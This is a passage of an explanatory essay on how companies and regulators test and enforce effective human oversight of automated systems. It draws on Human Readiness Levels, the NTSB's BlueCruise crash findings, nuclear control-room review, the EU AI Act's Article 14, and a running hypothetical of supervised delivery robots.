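The Human Readiness Level scale puts tests like these in order. The American National Standards Institute approved it in September 2021 as ANSI/HFES 400-2021. Its designers modelled it on the Technology Readiness Levels that governments and companies use to describe how mature a technology is (Steelman and Handley, 2021, *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*).

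The scale has nine levels. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research on people, the concept for their work and the resulting requirements. At level 4 the team tries out ideas with models and tests of single tasks. At level 5 it evaluates prototypes in simulations of parts of the job, and at level 6 it demonstrates the mature design in a realistic setting. Level 7 requires tests with representative users in the operational environment, and level 8 requires approval of the completed system in real operations. Level 9 requires successful use across the full range of operating conditions, with "systematic monitoring of human system performance". The grocery company's mock office would be at about level 5, and a successful month with ten robots on real streets would be at about level 7.

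Johns Hopkins APL (2022), a US research laboratory, describes an Army technology that was not ready for its users. Among other problems, its requirements did not include portability, and the engineers had not considered users' physical or mental limits. A readiness check at level 3 should have caught this.

Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield (2024) explain in *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design* that a team answers a standard set of questions to arrive at a single number. A manager can easily compare that number with the technology's level, but it doesn't show which assumptions about people are untested. Handley (2025) points out in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* that the standard also doesn't specify how to produce the evidence. A company with weak tests could therefore give itself a high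 number. I would ask for the list of tested assumptions along with the number.

### Watching for trouble in service

After the launch, the company can check its claims with safety performance indicators. Each one is a count tied to a claim that the company made before release, with a threshold beyond which it has to treat the claim as doubtful, even if nobody has been hurt. For "confirm every crossing", the company might use these, again with invented figures:

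| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The software wrongly classifies fewer than 1 road in 1,000 as clear | Crossings that a supervisor refuses and a second reviewer judges unsafe | 12 in a day |
| Supervisors miss no more than 5 in 100 unsafe crossings | Planted crossings that supervisors approve | More than 40 of 600 in a month |
| Robots never wait more than 240 seconds | Longest wait | Any wait above 240 seconds |

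The fleet makes 6,000 crossings a day. If the software's error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and supervisors catch every error, the first indicator will average six a day and reach 12 by chance on about one day in 50. If the error rate doubles, it will reach 12 on about half of all days, so the company will notice quickly. A threshold of 15 would cut false alarms to about one every two years, but would catch the doubled rate on fewer than a quarter of days. That might be a good trade-off if the company can tolerate a delay of a few days.

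The first indicator can also improve because supervisors have become careless and refuse fewer unsafe crossings. The company needs the planted crossings to distinguish this from a real improvement in the software.

### Crashes the manufacturer didn't know about

Indicators are useless if the company never hears about the events they count. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from an online message board its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators asked for details.

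Since 2021, US manufacturers have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA if a level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. These include crashes with a death, an airbag deployment or a vehicle that needs towing. By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, while Ford had filed 35. Tesla had learned of 83% of its crashes through telematics, the data that a car sends to its manufacturer. Ford's telematics did not show whether an airbag had gone off. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford called the emergency services automatically, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on.

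The NTSB accepts that differences between the systems may explain some of the disparity, but it considers the disparity too large for that to be the only cause and concludes that the official count is probably incomplete. Telematics probably doesn't explain all of the disparity either, because Tesla also accounts for more than half of the reports that didn't begin with telematics. Tesla's drivers may use level 2 systems more, but the reports don't show how many miles anyone drove with them. These counts are not a sound basis for ranking manufacturers, because a company that detects more of its crashes will look more dangerous than one that detects fewer.

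Recording can fail too. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason, but photographs and police video showed the car's hazard lights still flashing. In Philadelphia, the module kept only the last two seconds. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with level 2 systems to automatically notify the manufacturer of any crash the manufacturer must report.

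The grocery company can write this into its requirements before it builds a robot. After any contact or emergency stop, the robot might have to send the office, within one minute, the last two minutes of video, the software's score and version, and the supervisor's commands. Testers should check this by knocking a robot over and by cutting its power. But the robot won't report a cyclist it never detected, so the company also needs an easy way for the public to complain and somebody to review a random sample of crossings.

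### When to test again

According to *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, there is no consensus on how to test systems that contain AI, and companies prefer simulation because it saves time and money. For frequent software releases, the company could use simulation to choose which crossings people need to check. It might replay 10,000 recorded crossings and find 150 on which the old and new versions disagree. Supervisors could check these in 50 minutes, but the company should spread the checks over ordinary shifts so that the test crossings don't stand out.

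The company should also retest a stated limit when the supervisors' job changes, even if the robots' software stays the same. The old figure for missed crossings no longer applies once supervisors have a new screen, an extra robot or longer shifts. The same is true after a breached threshold, a new kind of accident or a change on the streets, such as a new cycle lane.

Repeating the old test may not be enough. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, and pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator. Boeing left the hazard rating unchanged, though the tests still didn't include the other alerts. The grocery company should update its test before each retest to include whatever has surprised it in service since the last one. If a power cut in November left a supervisor with four calls at once and frozen video, the December test should include both.

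## What standards and laws require during development

The grocery company can decide for itself what to test and when to test it again. A company that builds a nuclear power station in the United States can't, because a regulator reviews its analysis of the operators' work before the plant may run. Most rules for autonomous systems fall somewhere between these extremes. They differ in when they apply, which limits they name and who checks the result:

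| Instrument | When it applies | Human limits it names | Machine limits it names | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUREG-0711, for US nuclear plants | From planning to operation | Workload, time needed to act, number of operators | Failed instruments and displays | The regulator's staff |
| DoDI 5000.95, for US defence programmes | From concept to disposal | Number, skills and abilities of the people available | Hardly any | The programme and its own department |
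| UL 4600, for driverless products | From design to retirement | Misuse and mistakes by passengers, maintenance staff and road users | Leaving the operational design domain, faults in sensors and learned components | An independent assessor |
| AI guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency | From design to operation | Difficulty understanding the AI's output in time | Gaps in training data, inputs outside the domain | EASA |
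| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Design, before sale | Automation bias, misreading of output | None itself; other articles cover accuracy | Usually the developer |
| Euro NCAP's driver engagement protocol | The finished car | Long looks away, repeated glances, phone use | None; a separate protocol tests cruise control | Euro NCAP |

Only the last of these gives the human limits in seconds. The others mostly name a kind of limit and leave the developer to set its value.

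### From task analysis to approval in a nuclear control room

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant misread the state of a reactor, and part of its core melted. US regulations have since required companies planning new plants to design a control room that reflects current human factors principles before they commit to building the panels. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review this work using a guide called NUREG-0711. The guide's third revision, from 2012, has twelve elements.

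In a hypothetical plant, operators have 30 minutes to start a backup pump after the main pumps fail. The company applying to build the plant (the applicant) first reviews problems that operators of similar plants have had. It must then justify giving the job to people instead of an automatic system. In a task analysis, it works out what the operators must see, decide and do, and how long this takes. If the plant's risk analysis shows that failing to start the pump would substantially increase the danger, the applicant must treat starting it as an "important human action" and account for it in the staffing, screens, procedures and training.

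Next, the applicant checks that the control room provides everything the task analysis calls for and that the displays follow accepted guidance. Complete crews then work through demanding scenarios in a realistic simulator, and the applicant judges their performance by criteria it set in advance. If one crew takes 34 minutes because the pump's status was on a screen nobody had open, the applicant has to record the discrepancy and either correct it or justify leaving it.

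The NRC's reviewers compare the submission with the criteria for each element. They can question the applicant and audit its records before writing their conclusions in a safety evaluation. The criteria are guidance, so an applicant may use another method if it can show that the method meets the regulations. Reviewers can also approve a detailed plan for unfinished work and leave the results for later inspection. This is sensible for a project that takes many years, but such an approval covers only the method and is given before anyone knows whether the operators will start the pump in time.

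The simulator test also uses a small sample. If one crew in five would start the pump too late, three crews would still all succeed about half the time.

### Defence, driverless products and aviation

DoDI 5000.95, a US Defense Department instruction from 2022, requires programmes to consider people throughout the development of a system. It covers seven subjects, including human factors engineering, training, manpower (how many people the system needs) and personnel (what abilities they must have). Programmes are meant to consider these subjects together. For example, simpler software may save money but require more operators or longer training, so the manager should count that cost before choosing it. Programmes can use Human Readiness Levels to report their progress. But the department checks work on systems it wants for itself, so it is less independent than the NRC, which doesn't build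 the reactors it regulates.

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for driverless cars and similar products. The third edition, from 2023, added more material on heavy lorries. A developer who follows the standard writes a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many topics the argument should address, such as dirty sensors and unusual road users, which helps developers avoid overlooking them. It complements ISO 21448. It sets no maximum crash rate, so the developer has to choose and defend one. The standard is for products that drive without human supervision, so the grocery company would have to add its own claims about how many robots a supervisor can handle.

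The second issue of EASA's guidance on machine learning, published in 2024, classifies applications by how people and AI share the work. At level 1, the AI assists a person. At level 2, the person and the AI work as a team, and the AI may carry out some decisions under the person's oversight. The applicant has to describe the operational design domain, show that the training data cover it, and explain how tasks are divided. The applicant must also work out what explanation the pilot or controller needs and when, because a pilot with ten seconds to act can't use an explanation that takes a minute to read. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications based on this work, but they don't cover level 3, at which the AI acts with little or no human oversight.

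### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it isn't working properly, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, decide to disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer must build in the measures this requires where possible, or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority.

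The article's only numerical requirement is that, with some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. The second confirmation adds less protection than it seems to if both people look at the same blurred photograph.

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU legislation, though lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they add to those rules. It also doesn't define "effectively" or provide a way to test for it. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to supply such details, and developers who follow the approved versions will be presumed to comply. The standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026,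 those duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks, including the AI Act, for describing what overseers must be able to do without addressing whether they realistically can at each decision. They add that developers and regulators rarely ask whether a given system can be overseen effectively at all. In practice, most of the burden falls on users, whose software displays instructions to double-check its output but provides few ways to do so.

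Article 14 seems better read as putting the first duty on the developer. On that reading, a system that produces decisions faster than anyone can judge them breaks the law however many warnings it displays, because people can't oversee it effectively. But for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the developer assesses its own system, and without a test it can easily conclude that oversight is effective. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection. The San Antonio driver understood BlueCruise's limitations and still relied on it too much.

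The standards could address much of this criticism by requiring developers to plant errors in the output, have representative users review it at the normal pace, and report how many errors the users miss. If the standards require only a stop button and a training record, the criticism from Mitchell and colleagues will be correct.

### Hands-free driving in the United States

When Ford built the two cars that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, there were no minimum federal safety standards for their cruise control, lane centring or automatic emergency braking. The US Department of Transportation has issued four versions of its automated vehicle policy, but according to the NTSB, they cover only level 3 and above. The NTSB's vice chair, Michael Graham, told a hearing that these systems can therefore vary greatly between carmakers, the Associated Press reported. In an insurance industry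 study that the NTSB cites, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their level 2 car as fully self-driving also varied by manufacturer, from 12% to 52%.

In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations:

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines on keeping drivers engaged, reducing misuse, running other safety systems alongside the automation, and setting its top speed by what the whole system can handle |
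| NHTSA | Require new level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes |
| NHTSA | Require them to record whether the automation was available and active, what alerts it gave and what faults occurred |
| NHTSA | Require driver monitors that add up short glances, distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it, and time their alerts to keep looks away short |
| Ford | Make the same improvements to the driver monitor in its new vehicles |
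| Ford | Keep emergency braking on while BlueCruise is running, and limit speeding according to the system's abilities and the road |

The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations. It asked for replies within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 13 July. Ford had already said it would consider them. NHTSA said it would review them and noted that it already had three pending investigations into BlueCruise, according to Shepardson of Reuters.

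On 10 June, NHTSA asked for comments on another planned study, which will test 48 drivers in a simulator, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026). The study will compare an ordinary monitor, which tracks the driver's head and eyes, with one that also uses heart rate, how the car is handling and whether the driver has looked at hazards. Each participant will take four ten-minute drives while reading out numbers from a tablet, and in the last drive they will have to brake or otherwise avoid a collision. The results should help show which monitor detects distraction and which one annoys people, but not how drivers behave after a year without incident.

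The study is part of NHTSA's response to a 2021 law that ordered a standard for technology to prevent drunk driving. NHTSA missed the deadline for that standard. In 2020, the NTSB had also asked NHTSA to work with SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring. NHTSA told the NTSB in 2025 that SAE had shown little interest, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to write the standards alone.

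Much of NHTSA's recent rule-making concerns vehicles with no driver. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles without manual controls, and withdrew plans for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget's list of planned rules includes an entry on tests for systems that act as the sole driver. These rules may be worthwhile, but they don't help people who have to supervise a level 2 car.

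The EU has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) presents this requirement and the American approach as opposite bets on safety. That is a little misleading, because the American proposals are for cars without a driver, and a regulator could sensibly adopt both.

To get a top rating from Euro NCAP, a car must do more than EU law requires. Its driver monitor must issue an alert when the driver has looked away for three seconds, compared with five in the Fords, and must detect a phone held near the top of the steering wheel. Since 2024 Euro NCAP has also tested how cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle, at speeds up to about 81 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, tests whether a monitor notices a driver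 holding a phone-sized object. It also hangs a weight on the steering wheel to see whether it fools a system that requires hands on the wheel. Carmakers can ignore both organisations' criteria, but their cars will get worse ratings.

### Whether rules change designs

Comparing similar products developed with and without a rule would give the best evidence of the rule's effect, but such comparisons are rare. A few cases suggest that rules and recommendations affect what companies build.

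NuScale, an American reactor company, planned to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room, but the usual staffing rules didn't cover more than two reactors per control room. After NuScale analysed the operators' tasks and tested crews in a simulator, the NRC accepted a minimum of six licensed operators. In 2021, after further tests, it accepted three. The review required NuScale to test its staffing figure before anyone built the plant, which the grocery company failed to do with its ten supervisors. But NuScale wanted fewer operators, so the case doesn't show that the review made the design safer.

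Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on mapped highways and tracks the driver's eyes with a camera. Both features fit recommendations that the NTSB made to six other carmakers in 2017, before Ford sold level 2 cars. Ford may have followed those recommendations, or it may have followed General Motors, whose Super Cruise already had both features.

Equipment rules have a more obvious effect. Since July 2022 the EU has required new car models to record the state of all their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. In the Philadelphia crash, the BlueCruise module recorded two seconds, because no American rule required it to record anything. NHTSA had planned to propose recording requirements for partial automation but dropped the plan in 2025.

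A rule is most likely to become a formality when a company can satisfy it without finding out how people perform. NHTSA's voluntary 2013 guidelines recommend that screens in cars not draw the driver's eyes from the road for more than two seconds at a time. The San Antonio driver barely saw the road, even though his last three glances at his screen were each shorter than two seconds.

Good ratings can also make a system seem safer than it is. IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports had both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, but they disagreed about some other cars. Drivers adapt to safeguards, too. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, cited a study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers learned the sequence of alerts and found moments when they could do something else. A monitor that passes its test with new drivers may therefore work less well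 with the same drivers six months later.

The grocery company could produce a convincing compliance file for "confirm every crossing" under the five points in Article 14. Its supervisors have a manual on the software's limits, a warning about automation bias, a guide to the score, a "refuse" button and a "stop" button. In the invented figures from the check after launch, they still approve 30 of every 100 unsafe crossings in the last hour of a shift. An inspector who reads the file will miss this unless they also ask for the results of the latest planted crossings, sorted by hour of the shift.
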